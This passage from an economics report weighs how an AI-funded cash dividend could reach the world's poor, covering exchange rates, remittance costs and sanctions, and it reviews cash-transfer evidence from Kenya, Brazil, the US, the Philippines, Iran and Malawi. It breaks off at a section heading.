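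**Sanctions.** The United States usually permits humanitarian aid to countries under sanctions, and in 2022 the UN Security Council exempted such aid from its own asset freezes. Banks can still refuse to handle the payments. A universal dividend would have to exclude the officials and generals on the sanctions list. A fund owned by an AI company might also need its own licence, because exemptions written for charities may not cover it.

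**The exchange rate.** In Kenya, a large buyer can exchange dollars at close to the market rate. Where the central bank sets an official rate well below the street rate, conversion can cost more than every other part of delivery combined. In 2025 Malawi's official rate was about 1,730 kwacha to the dollar, while street dealers paid more than twice that. Aid programmes are legally required to use the official rate, so a $700 payment became 1.2 million kwacha instead of the well over 2.4 million it would have fetched on the street. The recipient loses less than the full difference, because some shop prices follow the official rate. But part of the gift goes to whoever can buy the programme's dollars from a bank at that rate.

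The problem was worse in Lebanon. After the currency collapsed in 2019, banks converted the UN's dollar aid for refugees and poor Lebanese families into Lebanese pounds at rates far below the street rate. The Thomson Reuters Foundation calculated in 2021 that at least $250 million of aid had been lost this way. A funder can sometimes avoid this loss by paying recipients in dollars or stablecoins, if the central bank agrees.

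### One large transfer or a million small ones

The best-known prices for sending money to poor countries are those that migrants pay. The World Bank's September 2025 *Remittance Prices Worldwide* report, which covers 367 country-to-country routes, puts the global average at 6.36% of the amount sent. The FSB's newer figure for a transfer of $200 is 5.7%, but according to 日本時事新聞, the fall comes from a technical change in 2026, when the FSB revised what counts as $200 in several currencies. Without that change, the average would have been 6.2%, almost the same as in 2023. Sending $200 to sub-Saharan Africa costs 6.6%, the most of any region.

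The cost also depends on how the money is sent. In late 2024 the World Bank found that banks charged an average of 13.4%, while transfers that arrived as mobile money cost 3.88%. Global Issues' *Money sent home by migrants nearly doubles in a decade* (2026) reported that IFAD, the UN's agricultural fund, also found digital services cheaper, at about 4.6% compared with 7.3% for others. Only 35% of the services IFAD measured in 2025 were digital from sender to recipient, so most still involved cash at one end.

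A windfall fund need not pay these prices. Each migrant's transfer requires a separate identity check, often a shop with staff, and a profit margin on a small currency exchange. A fund goes through the checks on itself once and bargains over the exchange rate for the whole sum. Suppose it sends $22 each to a million Kenyans:

| | A million international transfers | One international transfer, then local payments |
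|---|---|---|
| Assumed price | 6.36% of the total | $50 wire fee, 0.5% on the exchange, 1% for local payments |
| Total cost | $1.4 million | About $330,000 |
| Cost per recipient | $1.40 | 33 cents |

The left-hand column understates the cost of small transfers, because the World Bank's average is for larger sums and the percentage usually rises as the amount falls. For transfers of $500, for instance, the FSB's average is only 3.8%. Payments from businesses to individuals abroad cost an average of 1.8%, which is closer to what a fund should expect. Recipients may also be charged. For sums under $500, 日本時事新聞 gives an average charge of 1.4%, plus 0.9% if the money has to be converted.

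International payment channels are already large enough to carry a windfall. According to IFAD, migrants sent $728.6 billion to low- and middle-income countries in 2025, more than twice the yearly cost of nearly ending extreme poverty. But only $124.2 billion of that went to Africa, where Egypt received the most. A programme for the world's poorest would have to send much more to countries that now receive little, where banks have fewer correspondent banks abroad and fewer buyers for the dollars.

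### Where the route is closed or unreliable

Average transfer costs hide extreme differences between countries. In early 2025, sending $200 to Sudan cost 43.35%, or about $87, while sending it to Malawi cost 3.01%, according to Open Ordinal's *Sending money to Sub-Saharan Africa* (2026), which used World Bank data. Malawi's low figure can be misleading, because a cheap transfer can still lose much of its value at a poor official exchange rate.

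War, sanctions or a shortage of banknotes can close the ordinary route altogether. Most of these descriptions are of conditions in 2025:

| Place | Main obstacle | How money has got through |
|---|---|---|
| North Korea | Sanctions, and a government that lets no outside group pay people | No route for regular cash aid |
| Afghanistan | Foreign banks avoid Afghan ones | UN flights carrying banknotes |
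| Sudan | War has closed many bank branches and made cash scarce | A local banking app and informal traders |
| Yemen | Two rival central banks with different exchange rates | Exchange shops and local transfer networks |
| Gaza | Hardly any new banknotes, with dealers taking up to 40% to supply cash | Phone wallets, in shops that accept them |
| Venezuela (2026) | Sanctions, scarce cash and official limits on cash aid | A route that GiveDirectly found after the earthquakes |

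Afghanistan is the best evidence that a funder can work around a broken banking system on a large scale. After the Taliban took power in 2021, the UN began flying in US banknotes, about $2.9 billion by early 2024, according to the US inspector general for Afghanistan. The UN deposited them in a private bank and used them to pay for aid. But moving that much cash requires insurance, guards and people to count it, and critics objected that the dollars also helped the Taliban by supporting the Afghan currency.

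GiveDirectly paid more than 3,700 people in Venezuela within 21 days of the June 2026 earthquakes, through a route it says others had thought impossible. A funder should therefore ask local groups before ruling a country out. But paying 3,700 people once is far easier than paying 28 million every month, and a bank that tolerates a small emergency programme may refuse a permanent one.

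## What the money does for recipients and their neighbours

A payment is worth more than its face value if it also raises the incomes of people who received nothing. The best evidence that this can happen comes from Siaya County in western Kenya, where GiveDirectly gave about $1,000 to each of more than 10,500 poor households, mostly in 2015 and 2016.

### A grant of $1,000 in western Kenya

Egger, Haushofer and colleagues (2022), in *General Equilibrium Effects of Cash Transfers*, used two lotteries to decide which villages received grants. The first assigned groups of neighbouring villages to get many grants or few. The second selected two thirds of the villages in the high-grant groups and one third in the low-grant groups. In the selected villages, every household with a thatched roof qualified, about one in three. Each received three M-Pesa payments over eight months, together worth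 75% of a year's spending for a typical recipient. Because the amount of money arriving nearby was random, the researchers could measure its effects on people who received none.

A year and a half after the payments began, both recipients and neighbours who had received no grant were spending about 13% more than they would have without the programme. The neighbours earned the extra money, mainly through wages, and gifts between households hardly changed. Business revenue rose by 65% in the villages with grants and by 48% in the villages without them. Recipients worked as much as before and did not noticeably increase their spending on alcohol, tobacco and gambling.

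The two 13% figures match partly because recipients had probably spent much of their grant before the survey. Most of the neighbours' gains went to households that were too well off to qualify, so a programme cannot count on spillovers to help the poor people it misses.

Higher spending raised prices too little to cancel the gains. The researchers checked 70 products every month in 61 markets and found that prices rose by an average of 0.1%, and by less than 1% even in the months when the most money arrived. They suspect this was because local businesses had time to spare. The average business outside farming served fewer than two customers an hour, so a miller could grind more grain without buying another mill.

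### How a dollar became $2.50

The researchers estimate a transfer multiplier of about 2.5, meaning that a $1,000 grant would raise local output by about $2,500 over 29 months, with both amounts adjusted for inflation.

To see how this is possible, follow one dollar. Recipients spent about 93 cents of it within 27 months, and at least four fifths of that went on goods and work from the area, or roughly 76 cents. If the shopkeepers and labourers who earned the 76 cents also spent 76% of it locally, and so on, the total would be:

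0.76 + 0.76² + 0.76³ + … = 0.76 / (1 − 0.76) ≈ 3.2

This is a simple textbook model, so the team also measured the multiplier directly in two ways. They got 2.58 by adding up extra household spending and business investment, and 2.47 by adding up extra profits, wages, rents and taxes. The close agreement is reassuring because the two methods use largely separate survey questions.

The multiplier is much less certain than a single figure suggests. The average of the two estimates has a standard error of 1.39, so a rough 95% range runs from about zero to five. If the true multiplier were 1, chance would produce an average this high about one time in seven. Much of the uncertainty comes from the first months after the payments, when the team interviewed few households. Leaving out the first nine months lowers the two estimates to 2.07 and 1.44. The team registered in advance its plan to estimate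 a multiplier, but not the full method. One of the five researchers, Paul Niehaus, chairs GiveDirectly's board.

Knight gives examples of businesses that might produce a multiplier in Malawi. Since GiveDirectly's money reached the village of Kamala in February 2026, residents have bought the area's first refrigerator to sell chilled water, and opened a food stall and a makeshift cinema that charges 12 cents a ticket. These examples show what recipients first spent the money on, but not how often it changed hands afterwards.

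### Fewer infant deaths

For *Can Cash Transfers Save Lives?*, Walker, Shankar and colleagues (2025) returned to the Siaya villages and recorded more than 100,000 births over more than a decade. Among recipient households with a pregnancy during the payment period, deaths before age one fell by 19 per 1,000 births, or 48%, and deaths before age five fell by 45%. After a correction for the number of outcomes tested, results this strong would occur by chance about one time in 25.

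An important reason infant deaths fell seems to be that mothers worked less around childbirth. In the last three months of pregnancy and the first three after birth, women in recipient households worked 24 fewer hours a week, a drop of about half. Hospital births also rose by 45%, and women with infants reported better health. Deaths from complications of birth and in the first weeks of life fell the most. Medical care cannot be the whole explanation, because infant deaths also fell substantially far from hospitals, where hospital births did not clearly increase.

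The benefit disappeared if a family's last payment came before the third trimester, and it faded quickly when the money arrived more than three months from the birth. Deaths fell most in families that learned about the grant after the pregnancy had begun, so the result cannot be due to healthier women choosing to have children when the money came. The payments saved lives mainly in households whose spending rose least. Some families apparently used the money to let a mother rest, which would not show up in a survey of income or spending.

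A smaller experiment in Rwanda also found fewer child deaths among cash recipients. Craig McIntosh and Andrew Zeitlin counted two, compared with 13 in the comparison group, but the difference is not statistically significant once they correct for the number of outcomes they tested.

A monthly dividend would reach every pregnancy without anyone having to time the payments. But $22 a month comes to only $132 over the six months that matter most, while each of the two main payments in Siaya was about $460. A fund could let pregnant women draw a year's payments early. GiveDirectly is piloting cash for pregnant women in Kenya, though it accepts that its programmes "will always have a higher cost per life saved" than the health programmes it compares them with. Walker and colleagues, however, calculate that grants given only to women in the third trimester would save lives about as cheaply as several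 health measures that the World Health Organization recommends.

### One payment, two years or twelve

Most plans for an AI dividend involve regular payments, and another Kenyan experiment compares these with a lump sum. Banerjee, Faye and colleagues (2023), in *Universal Basic Income*, describe a trial in 295 villages in Siaya and Bomet counties. GiveDirectly paid every adult in the chosen villages, rich or poor:

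- In 71 villages, each adult got about $500, in two instalments two months apart.
- In 80 villages, each got 75 cents a day, in monthly payments, for two years.
- In 44 villages, each got the same monthly payments with a promise that they would last 12 years.

The other 100 villages received nothing. The monthly payment is about $23, close to the $22 in this report's worked example, but the trial paid only adults.

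The main results come from surveys in late 2019 and early 2020, just before the two-year payments ended. By then, adults in all three groups had received roughly the same amount, but only those with the 12-year promise expected more. The table compares each group with the villages that received nothing. "Uncertain" marks a change too small to distinguish from chance.

| Outcome | Lump sum | Two years | Twelve years |
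|---|---|---|---|
| Number of businesses | +20% | +5% (uncertain) | +14% |
| Business revenue minus costs | +65% | +27% | +52% |
| Household income, without the payments | +51% | +27% | +20% (uncertain) |
| Household consumption | +7% | +8% | +5% (uncertain) |
| Total hours worked | No clear change | No clear change | No clear change |
| Adults at risk of depression (47% without payments) | −4 points | −7 points | −8 points |

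Allardice, GiveDirectly's former chief executive, overstated the case for lump sums in claiming that they did better on every indicator. They clearly beat the two-year payments on the number of businesses and on revenue, but most of their economic advantages over the 12-year payments could be due to chance. Lump sums reduced depression only about half as much as the 12-year payments did, a statistically significant difference. Families with two-year payments also ate more varied food than families with lump sums. But only the lump sums clearly improved children's scores in the primary school leaving exam and reduced domestic violence.

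Allardice has a stronger case on cost. Twelve years of payments come to about $3,285 per adult, more than six times the lump sum. Zeitlin, who was not involved in the trial, told Michigan Public (2023) that lump sums had done impressively well compared with promised payments worth far more.

Recipients of the 12-year payments did better in business than recipients of the two-year payments, even though both groups had received the same amount so far. Banerjee and colleagues explain this with a model in which a new business needs a large sum up front. In one simulation, the business costs $2,900. People with a lump sum buy it at once, and people promised 12 years of payments save until they can afford it. People with two-year payments never buy it, because their extra income would stop soon after they had saved enough. If the cost is halved, all three groups invest immediately.

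Savings clubs offer some support for this explanation. In a typical club, twelve neighbours might each put $10 a month into a pot, and each month a different member takes the whole $120. Households in the 12-year villages paid $192 a year more into such clubs than households in villages without payments, while those in the two-year villages paid $22 more (both amounts are adjusted for local prices). Many households in the 12-year villages were evidently using the clubs to turn small payments into larger sums.

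The researchers suggest that lump sums did less for depression because recipients had already risked their money and had no more to fall back on. *Effects of a Universal Basic Income during the pandemic* (Banerjee, Faye and colleagues, 2020) reports a phone survey in which recipients were modestly less often hungry, ill or depressed than people without payments, but had lost the extra income from their new businesses. According to J-PAL's *The Effects Of A Universal Basic Income In Kenya*, the long-term payments had the most durable effects, but no group's payments fully made up for lost income.

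It is unclear how long the gains from lump sums will last. In northern Uganda, Christopher Blattman, Nathan Fiala and Sebastian Martinez studied grants of about $400 per person to young people who wanted to start a trade. After four years, recipients earned 38% more than applicants who lost the grant lottery, but after nine years those applicants had largely caught up. The 12-year payments in Kenya run until about 2030, so people in those villages may still pull ahead.

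The trial was also less suited than the Siaya experiment to measuring effects on prices and on neighbouring villages. In the Effective Altruism Forum discussion *Early findings from the world's largest UBI study*, a commenter asked the researchers to track people in nearby villages, because benefits there could add a lot to the good done per dollar.

### What Bolsa Família did in Brazil

Brazil's government has made modest monthly payments to millions of poor families through Bolsa Família since 2003. Most of an AI windfall would also have to go through governments, so the programme is a closer model than the Kenyan trials, in which a charity paid people in a few hundred villages. Bolsa Família requires families to keep their children in school and take them for vaccinations and check-ups. The government did not choose recipients by lottery, so researchers have had to compare places and families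 that may have differed in other ways.

Davide Rasella and colleagues (2013) studied child deaths in 2,853 municipalities between 2004 and 2009. Where the programme had covered nearly all eligible families for several years, deaths before age five were 17% lower than where coverage was low. Deaths from malnutrition were 65% lower and deaths from diarrhoea 53% lower. Money for food should reduce deaths from these causes, which makes the result more believable. The researchers adjusted for a large expansion of local clinics, but well-run municipalities may have enrolled families sooner and also cared for children better.

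The effects on schooling were positive but smaller. Paul Glewwe and Ana Lucia Kassouf (2012) estimated that the programme, together with its predecessor, raised enrolment by about 5.5% in the first four grades and 6.5% in the next four. They doubted that the children's higher future wages alone would repay the cost. An AI dividend without conditions might have an even smaller effect on schooling. Banerjee and colleagues note that in an experiment in Malawi comparing cash with and without a schooling requirement, most of the effect on education came from the requirement.

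**Formal work.** Critics of Bolsa Família worry that it discourages people from taking registered jobs, because officials can see those wages and stop the benefit. Alan de Brauw and colleagues found partial support for this. Families worked as much in total, but shifted about eight hours a week per working-age member from formal to informal work.

François Gerard, Joana Naritomi and Joana Silva (2021), in *Cash Transfers and Formal Labor Markets*, studied whole municipalities instead of single families. When the government expanded the programme in 2009, formal employment grew more in municipalities that gained more recipients. The two studies are compatible, since a mother may avoid a registered job while her spending helps a local shop hire somebody else. In the municipal data, the extra jobs outnumbered any that recipients gave up. A universal payment should raise formal employment more,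 because nobody would lose it by declaring a wage.

### Evidence from other countries

Aaron Richterman and colleagues (2023) compared death rates between 2000 and 2019 in 37 low- and middle-income countries, 16 of which introduced large government cash programmes in that time. Starting a programme was associated with a 20% fall in the risk of death for women and an 8% fall for children under five, with no clear change for men. The reductions were larger where programmes covered more of the population and paid more.

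The 8% is lower than the 45% in Siaya, but it is an average over all children, many of whom lived in families that received nothing. The figure for women also averages in those who received nothing, so it is surprisingly large. Governments that start cash programmes may also improve clinics or roads, so cash may not have caused the whole effect. The Siaya experiment does not have this problem, and its result makes a real effect on children much more plausible.

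The wider evidence is also favourable. Knight (2026), in *U.S. National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER) publishes meta-analisis*, describes a paper that pools 115 studies of 72 unconditional programmes in poorer countries. The paper reports clear gains on ten of thirteen outcomes, including food security, income, school enrolment, psychological wellbeing, children's height and the amount recipients worked, which rose slightly on average.

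### Weaker results in rich countries

American trials have been more disappointing. In *Right on Time* (2026), the Economic Security Project, which campaigns for regular, unrestricted payments, counts more than 250 US pilots of them over the past decade. Many of the pilots were too small to reveal much.

The most informative trial is by OpenResearch, a nonprofit that Sam Altman helped to fund. Starting in late 2020, it gave $1,000 a month for three years to 1,000 low-income adults, chosen by lottery, in Texas and Illinois. A comparison group of 2,000 people received $50 a month. The larger payment raised the average recipient's household income by about 40%.

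In 2024, Eva Vivalt, Elizabeth Rhodes and colleagues reported that recipients worked 1.3 to 1.4 hours less a week than the comparison group, and that the share in the labour force was two percentage points lower. Recipients' own income, excluding the payments, was about $1,500 a year lower. They received $11,400 a year more in payments than the comparison group, so their other income was about 13 cents lower for each extra dollar. Recipients' partners also worked less. The researchers had hoped that people would use the money to find better jobs, but saw no sign that they did.

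Recipients spent more, especially on housing, food and transport. In the first year they also felt less stressed and had more reliable access to food, but these gains had largely faded by the second. They used more medical care without becoming measurably healthier. Another American trial, Baby's First Years, gave poor mothers either $333 or $20 a month from their child's birth. By the age of four, the two groups of children showed no clear differences in language, behaviour or brain activity.

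The results were weaker than in Kenya, probably because many of the cheapest improvements had already happened. A poor woman in Texas will almost certainly give birth in a hospital whether or not she gets $1,000, and $1,000 covers little of the cost of opening a shop there. The size of the payments does not explain the difference, since they raised incomes by 40% for three years. The OpenResearch recipients were also scattered among millions of other people, so the trial could not have detected gains for their neighbours.

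Working less can benefit families. In Siaya, some babies seem to have survived because their mothers worked less, and some American parents may value an extra hour at home more than the wage. But a dividend in rich countries will probably give people mainly money and some free time, with little lasting improvement in their health or careers.

### What would carry over to an AI dividend

The average household in the Siaya experiment had 4.3 members. For a family of that size, the dividends in the earlier examples would come to:

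| Yearly dividend per person | Per household per year | Years to reach $1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| $27 | $116 | 8.6 |
| $44 | $189 | 5.3 |
| $118 | $507 | 2.0 |
| $264 | $1,135 | 0.9 |

At $264 a person, a family would get more every year than GiveDirectly gave each recipient family in Siaya as a one-time grant. The smallest dividends are well outside what the Kenyan experiments tested. Egger and colleagues found the effects were roughly proportional to the money an area received, which suggests that $116 a year would still do some good. But if starting a business takes a large sum, as in Banerjee and colleagues' model, people would spend small payments mostly on food and school costs unless they pooled them in savings clubs.

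**Permanent payments.** A three-year trial gives little evidence about whether people would stop working if payments were permanent. Alaska and Iran have paid whole populations for many years, and Banerjee and colleagues cite studies that found no fall in work in either place. Payments in these studies were not assigned at random, and Alaska's dividend is too small to live on, but the findings still suggest that mass idleness is unlikely at any sum an AI fund could soon afford.

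**Universal payments.** The Kenyan basic income trial paid every adult in a village, and local business still grew, so the spillovers do not depend on targeting the poor. But some of that growth may have been drawn from other villages. People did more of their shopping in their own village, and the number of households in the lump-sum villages rose by 13%, partly because newcomers moved in. If every village in the country received the money, none could grow by attracting its neighbours' customers. Money on that scale could also affect national prices and the exchange rate, whereas the Siaya grants were less than 0.1% of Kenya's output.

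**Businesses and jobs.** Most of the gains in Kenya came through shops, small workshops and local wages. AI software is unlikely to replace a village mill or a food stall soon, so these gains look fairly safe in the early years of a dividend. Families that rely on money from a relative's office job in the city are more exposed. The OpenResearch trial is probably a closer guide to how a dividend would affect office workers, but its recipients could usually find another job if they wanted one. If AI made office jobs scarce, it would be hard to blame a dividend for people working less, and starting a business might no longer be a good alternative for people competing with automated firms.

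A dividend could combine a lump sum with monthly payments. When an earlier GiveDirectly programme let Kenyan households choose, most preferred large payments to smaller, regular ones of equal total value. A fund could pay the first two years in advance and begin monthly payments in the third. The farmer in western Kenya would start with $528, about the size of the trial's lump sum, and would know that more was coming. But the fund would need twice its normal yearly budget at the start, and she would have no regular payment to fall back on if her business failed in those first two years.

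## Whether poor economies can absorb the money

The Siaya grants were too small to affect Kenya's national prices or exchange rate, but a worldwide programme could affect both. Sahoo and colleagues planned transfers that would cut extreme poverty to 1% in 23 countries. These would equal 11% of national output every year in the average country. They would have to be added to existing aid, which averaged 5% of output in the same countries in 2023.

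| Country | Yearly transfers | Share of national output | Compared with government revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malawi | $4.3 billion | 32% | 2.2 times |
| Madagascar | $4.9 billion | 31% | 2.8 times |
| Niger | $4.7 billion | 30% | 1.7 times |
| Ethiopia | $25.7 billion | 21% | 1.9 times |
| Kenya | $9.7 billion | 8% | About half |
| Nigeria | $31.2 billion | 6% | About three quarters |
| India | $17.2 billion | 0.5% | 2% |

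The 11% average gives Malawi as much weight as India, but total transfers would be only about 2.3% of the 23 countries' combined output. The strain would be greatest in the eleven countries where transfers would exceed a tenth of output. Those countries would receive about $72 billion of the $170 billion total. India could probably absorb its share with little effect on the rupee.

### Why experiments miss national effects

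Experiments that compare villages that get money with villages that don't can miss losses from a stronger currency, because all the villages use the same currency. Suppose payments across half a country raise incomes in the paid villages by 10%, while a stronger currency lowers everybody's income by 2%. The paid villages end up about 8% better off and the others 2% worse off. The gap is still 10 percentage points, so researchers would report a 10% gain.

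Comparing larger areas doesn't solve this problem. *The Macroeconomic Effects of Cash Transfers* (Mendes, Miyamoto and colleagues, 2024) found that a Brazilian state that received extra transfers worth 1% of its output grew 2.2% faster in the first year. The growth was concentrated in businesses that sell locally. But all Brazilian states share a currency and a central bank, so comparing them can't reveal any effect on the exchange rate or interest rates. Evidence about whole countries has to come from currency markets, economic models and a few national programmes.

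### What happens to the exchange rate

A fund that holds dollars has to sell them, because recipients need kwacha or shillings. When the fund sells a very large number of dollars, buyers offer less for each one. If a dollar initially buys 1,000 units of the local currency and that currency rises by 15%, a dollar then buys only about 870 units.

1. Each recipient gets 13% less local money for the same dollar payment.
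2. A farmer who grows tobacco for export also gets 13% less for each dollar of sales, while his local costs stay the same. Some exporters cut back or close.
3. Imported fuel and cooking oil become cheaper in local money, so people buy more of them.
4. People also spend more on things that the country cannot easily import, such as haircuts, rented rooms and fresh eggs. These prices rise unless local suppliers can quickly provide more.

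Economists call the damage to exporters "Dutch disease", after the trouble that Dutch manufacturers had when the Netherlands became a large gas exporter.

The dollars have to go somewhere, which gives a simple accounting rule. If *T* is the transfer, Δ*X* the change in exports, Δ*M* the change in imports and Δ*F* the extra dollars that people or the central bank keep as savings, then:

*T* + Δ*X* = Δ*M* + Δ*F*

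A country that receives $100 from abroad can import $100 more, export $100 less, save $100 or do some of each. Much of the benefit therefore comes through higher imports, which a stronger currency helps to increase. The danger is that export businesses close and the funder later stops paying, leaving the country without either source of income.

Sahoo and colleagues cite two very different estimates of how far a currency would rise. Gustavo Adler, Noëmie Lisack and Rui Mano (2019) found that central bank purchases of foreign currency worth 1% of national output lowered the real exchange rate, which adjusts for price differences between countries, by 1.4–1.7%. A fund that sold dollars should push the rate up by a similar amount.

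Paula Beltran and Chang He (2025) studied changes to the indices that bond funds follow. When a country's weight in an index rises, funds that track the index have to buy that country's bonds, and therefore its currency. An inflow of just 0.09% of output raised the currency's value by 1% within days, and the rise faded only partly over the next year. That is equivalent to a rise of about 11% for an inflow of 1% of output, roughly seven times the first estimate.

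Both methods have weaknesses that help explain the gap. Central banks often buy foreign currency because their own is already rising, which can hide part of the effect. Adler's team used statistical methods to correct for this, but they may not have removed all of the bias. Index changes have less to do with a country's economy, so they are a cleaner test of cause and effect, but the size of the inflow is uncertain. Beltran and He could calculate how much the tracking funds had to buy, but other investors may have bought too. If they bought as much as the funds did, the true effect per dollar would be half as large.

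For an inflow of 11% of output, the first estimate implies a rise of 15–19%, and the second implies more than 120%. The second figure should not be taken literally, because neither team studied inflows close to that size. The lower estimate seems a better starting point for a dividend that investors can anticipate years ahead, but even a 15–19% rise is large enough to hurt exporters.

### What Malawi would face

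About three quarters of Malawi's 21 million people live on less than $3 a day, and the country's yearly output is about $13 billion. The table applies the earlier dividend examples to the people below that line. The lower exchange-rate estimate is extrapolated far beyond the evidence it is based on.

| Yearly dividend per poor person | Total for Malawi | Share of output | Implied rise in the currency |
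|---|---|---|---|
| $44 | $0.7 billion | 5% | 7–9% |
| $118 | $1.9 billion | 14% | 20–24% |
| $264 | $4.2 billion | 32% | 45–54% |

The largest total is almost the same as the sum that Sahoo and colleagues calculated for Malawi using a different method. It is about four times the roughly $1 billion a year that Malawi earns from exporting goods. Even if those exports stopped, Malawians would have to import over $3 billion more a year to use all the dollars, which would roughly double their imports. Malawi has no coast, so most of these goods would have to come by road or rail through neighbouring countries.

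Tobacco growers would be especially exposed. Tobacco brings in more than half of Malawi's foreign exchange, according to CALP Network's *Adapting Cash Programming to Inflation, Depreciation and Economic Volatility in Malawi* (2023). Many growers are poor enough to receive the dividend, but workers and traders who depend on larger farms might lose more than they gain.

But smaller sums could help Malawi's economy a lot. The country imports most of its processed food, and CALP Network, an alliance of aid agencies that give out cash, explains that a shortage of dollars pushes up the price of imports. An extra $0.7 billion would ease the shortage. It might first narrow the gap between the street and official exchange rates, so the official rate might not rise as much as the table implies.

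Mendes, Miyamoto and colleagues (2026), in *Cash Transfers in Developing Countries*, modelled what would happen to Malawi's output. They used surveys from a GiveDirectly trial to estimate how much people spend locally and how often businesses change their prices. Then they simulated a one-off payment to a district with 0.5% of the population. These are the preliminary results from their April draft, for each dollar paid:

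| Rules on currency and saving abroad | Change in output in the paid district, first year | In the rest of Malawi, first year | National total, first year | National total after five years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No saving abroad, floating currency | About +$0.90 | About −$0.40 | +$0.50 | +$0.10 |
| Free saving abroad, floating currency | About +$0.90 | About +$0.50 | +$1.40 | +$0.50 |
| Free saving abroad, fixed currency | About +$0.90 | About +$0.90 | +$1.80 | +$0.30 |

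In the first row, the payment strengthens the kwacha and the rest of the country loses exports. If Malawians can freely save abroad, better-off households buy some of the incoming dollars, so the kwacha rises less. Malawi restricts such saving and manages its exchange rate, so it falls somewhere between these cases. When Mendes and colleagues expand the programme to 15% of the population under the first row's rules, the gain in the paid areas falls by about a fifth.

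The table counts only changes in what Malawi produces, not the dollar that recipients also receive, so even the lowest figure does not mean that Malawians lose by accepting the money. The model covers a single payment. If the dividend came every year, people would have less reason to save part of it, so saving abroad might do less to limit the currency's rise.

### Egg prices and child growth in the Philippines

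A price rise that barely changes the national average can still harm children. In *Cash Transfers, Food Prices, and Nutrition Impacts on Ineligible Children*, Filmer, Friedman and colleagues (2023) used a randomised trial of the Philippine government's regular benefit for poor families to study families who did not qualify. Among their young children, stunting (being too short for their age) rose by 11 percentage points, or 34%. The effect was larger in remote villages and where the payments added more to village income, and it was still present two and a half years after the programme began.

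The Center for Global Development's *When Does Cash Affect Prices?*, a post by one of the study's authors, traces the harm to fresh food prices. In the median village, 65% of households qualified for the benefit, which added 15–20% to total village income. In villages with at least that share of recipients, egg prices rose by up to 25%, while rice and sugar prices stayed the same. Traders can bring in rice from far away, but eggs break and spoil. Families without the benefit lived only slightly above a poverty line of about $2.15 a day, so they bought less of the more expensive food.

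This is consistent with the Kenyan finding that average prices barely moved. According to the post, prices rise when cash adds a lot to local demand and suppliers can't easily expand. Food prices also rose measurably in the most remote Kenyan markets. In addition, people usually spend more of an income they expect to last. The Philippine families expected their payments to continue for years, whereas the Siaya grants were temporary. An AI dividend would be closer to the Philippine programme in this respect.

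A universal dividend would give money to the families who lost out in the Philippines, which should protect many of their children. But if a village's supply of eggs stays the same and some people eat more, others must eat fewer, most likely those the payment system fails to reach.

### Iran's payments to a whole country

In December 2010, Iran began paying 455,000 rials a person each month, then worth about $45. The government funded the payments mainly by sharply raising the controlled prices of petrol, diesel, gas, electricity and bread. It deposited the first payments in bank accounts in advance and let families withdraw them on the day prices rose. The payments cost about 6% of national output and were worth more than a quarter of the median household's income.

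The World Bank estimated that the share of Iranians living on less than $5.50 a day fell from about 13% in 2009 to 8% in 2013, then rose in 2014 as inflation reduced what the payments could buy. Djavad Salehi-Isfahani and Mohammad Mostafavi-Dehzooei (2018) found no overall fall in work, and an increase among some women and self-employed men.

Inflation rose from about 12% in the year to March 2011 to more than 30% two years later. The payments have several rivals as an explanation:

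- **Higher energy prices.** Raising the price of fuel and bread lifted the cost of living directly, whatever the government did with the revenue.
- **Deficits.** The payments cost more than the price rises brought in, and the government borrowed to cover part of the gap. The central bank was also creating money for a large state housing programme.
- **Sanctions.** In 2012, American and European sanctions cut Iran's oil exports by around half. The rial lost more than half of its market value within a year, which made imports far more expensive.

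Iran's cash payments probably added to inflation in the first two years, mainly because the government did not fully fund them. They cannot explain most of the later changes in inflation, because the amount stayed at 455,000 rials while inflation fell to around 10% in 2016 and surged again after the United States left the nuclear agreement in 2018. The causes of inflation in the early years are much harder to separate because they came so close together.

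Iran is also a poor guide to how a foreign windfall would affect a currency. Iranians paid for their own dividend through higher fuel prices, so it brought in no new dollars, and the rial fell. A foreign fund would push the local currency up. Iran's dividend was also a fixed sum in rials, so it didn't rise when the rial fell. If a foreign fund set its dividend in dollars, recipients would get more local money whenever their currency fell.

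The government has replaced the payments with larger ones as prices have risen. In May 2022 it ended a subsidised exchange rate for most food imports and started paying 3 or 4 million rials a month to all but the richest Iranians. In January 2026, during protests over the cost of living, it announced a monthly credit of 10 million rials a person for basic foods, to cover about 80 million people. The credit was worth about $7, while the original 455,000 rials would have been worth about 33 cents at the same exchange rate.

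### GiveDirectly's programmes in Malawi

GiveDirectly paid about $550 to every adult in Khongoni, a rural area near Malawi's capital, Lilongwe, to test how much cash a local economy can absorb. Together, the payments roughly equalled a year of the area's output. GiveDirectly's *Can cash accelerate the end of extreme poverty?* (2025) reports that prices rose by about 1% compared with surrounding areas, and that the difference had disappeared after five months. Recipients spread their spending over several months and could shop in Lilongwe. Traders ordered more stock, and some told researchers they kept prices steady because customers would remember a sudden increase.

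This is impressive for such a large inflow, but it may not apply to remote villages, few of which have a capital city nearby. GiveDirectly's poverty figures are weaker evidence, because they come from its own surveys before and after the payments, with no comparison group. The share of adults above $3 a day rose from 36% to about 79% in a year. The 79% figure includes the estimated value to owners of new roofs, mattresses and solar panels, and without it the share is 65%. An earlier analysis had put the starting share at 18%, not 36%.

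A much better test is under way in Chiradzulu, a district of about 460,000 people in Malawi. *The General Equilibrium Effects of Large Universal Cash Transfers in Malawi* (Egger, Henning and colleagues, 2026) describes a lottery that chooses which villages get paid and how many neighbouring villages do too. About 104,000 adults will receive $550 each. The transfers equal 71% of a year's consumption in the paid villages and 28% of the whole district's output, compared with 4–5% in Siaya. The researchers had not estimated any effects when they published their plan in July 2026.

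GiveDirectly has since expanded to a second district and expects to enrol roughly 120,000 households by the end of 2026 (*We know cash transfers improve lives. Can they transform entire economies?*, GiveDirectly, 2026). It treats the effect on whole economies as an open question. In *The Macroeconomic Effects of Cash Transfers*, Egger et al. (2026) encourage several teams of economists to register predictions in return for access to the later data, which will make it harder to fit an explanation to any result after the fact.

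In *Slackness, Openness, and the Anatomy of Cash Transfer Multipliers*, Kim and VanVuren (2026) have already predicted that each dollar transferred in Malawi will raise local output by about $1.50, less than the $2.50 estimated in Kenya. They expect almost no change in prices, because Malawian shopkeepers and craftsmen spend much of the day waiting for customers. But their model assumes that world markets set the price of farm goods, so it could not produce a rise in egg prices like the one in the Philippines. It also leaves out the exchange rate.

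### Ways to limit the harm

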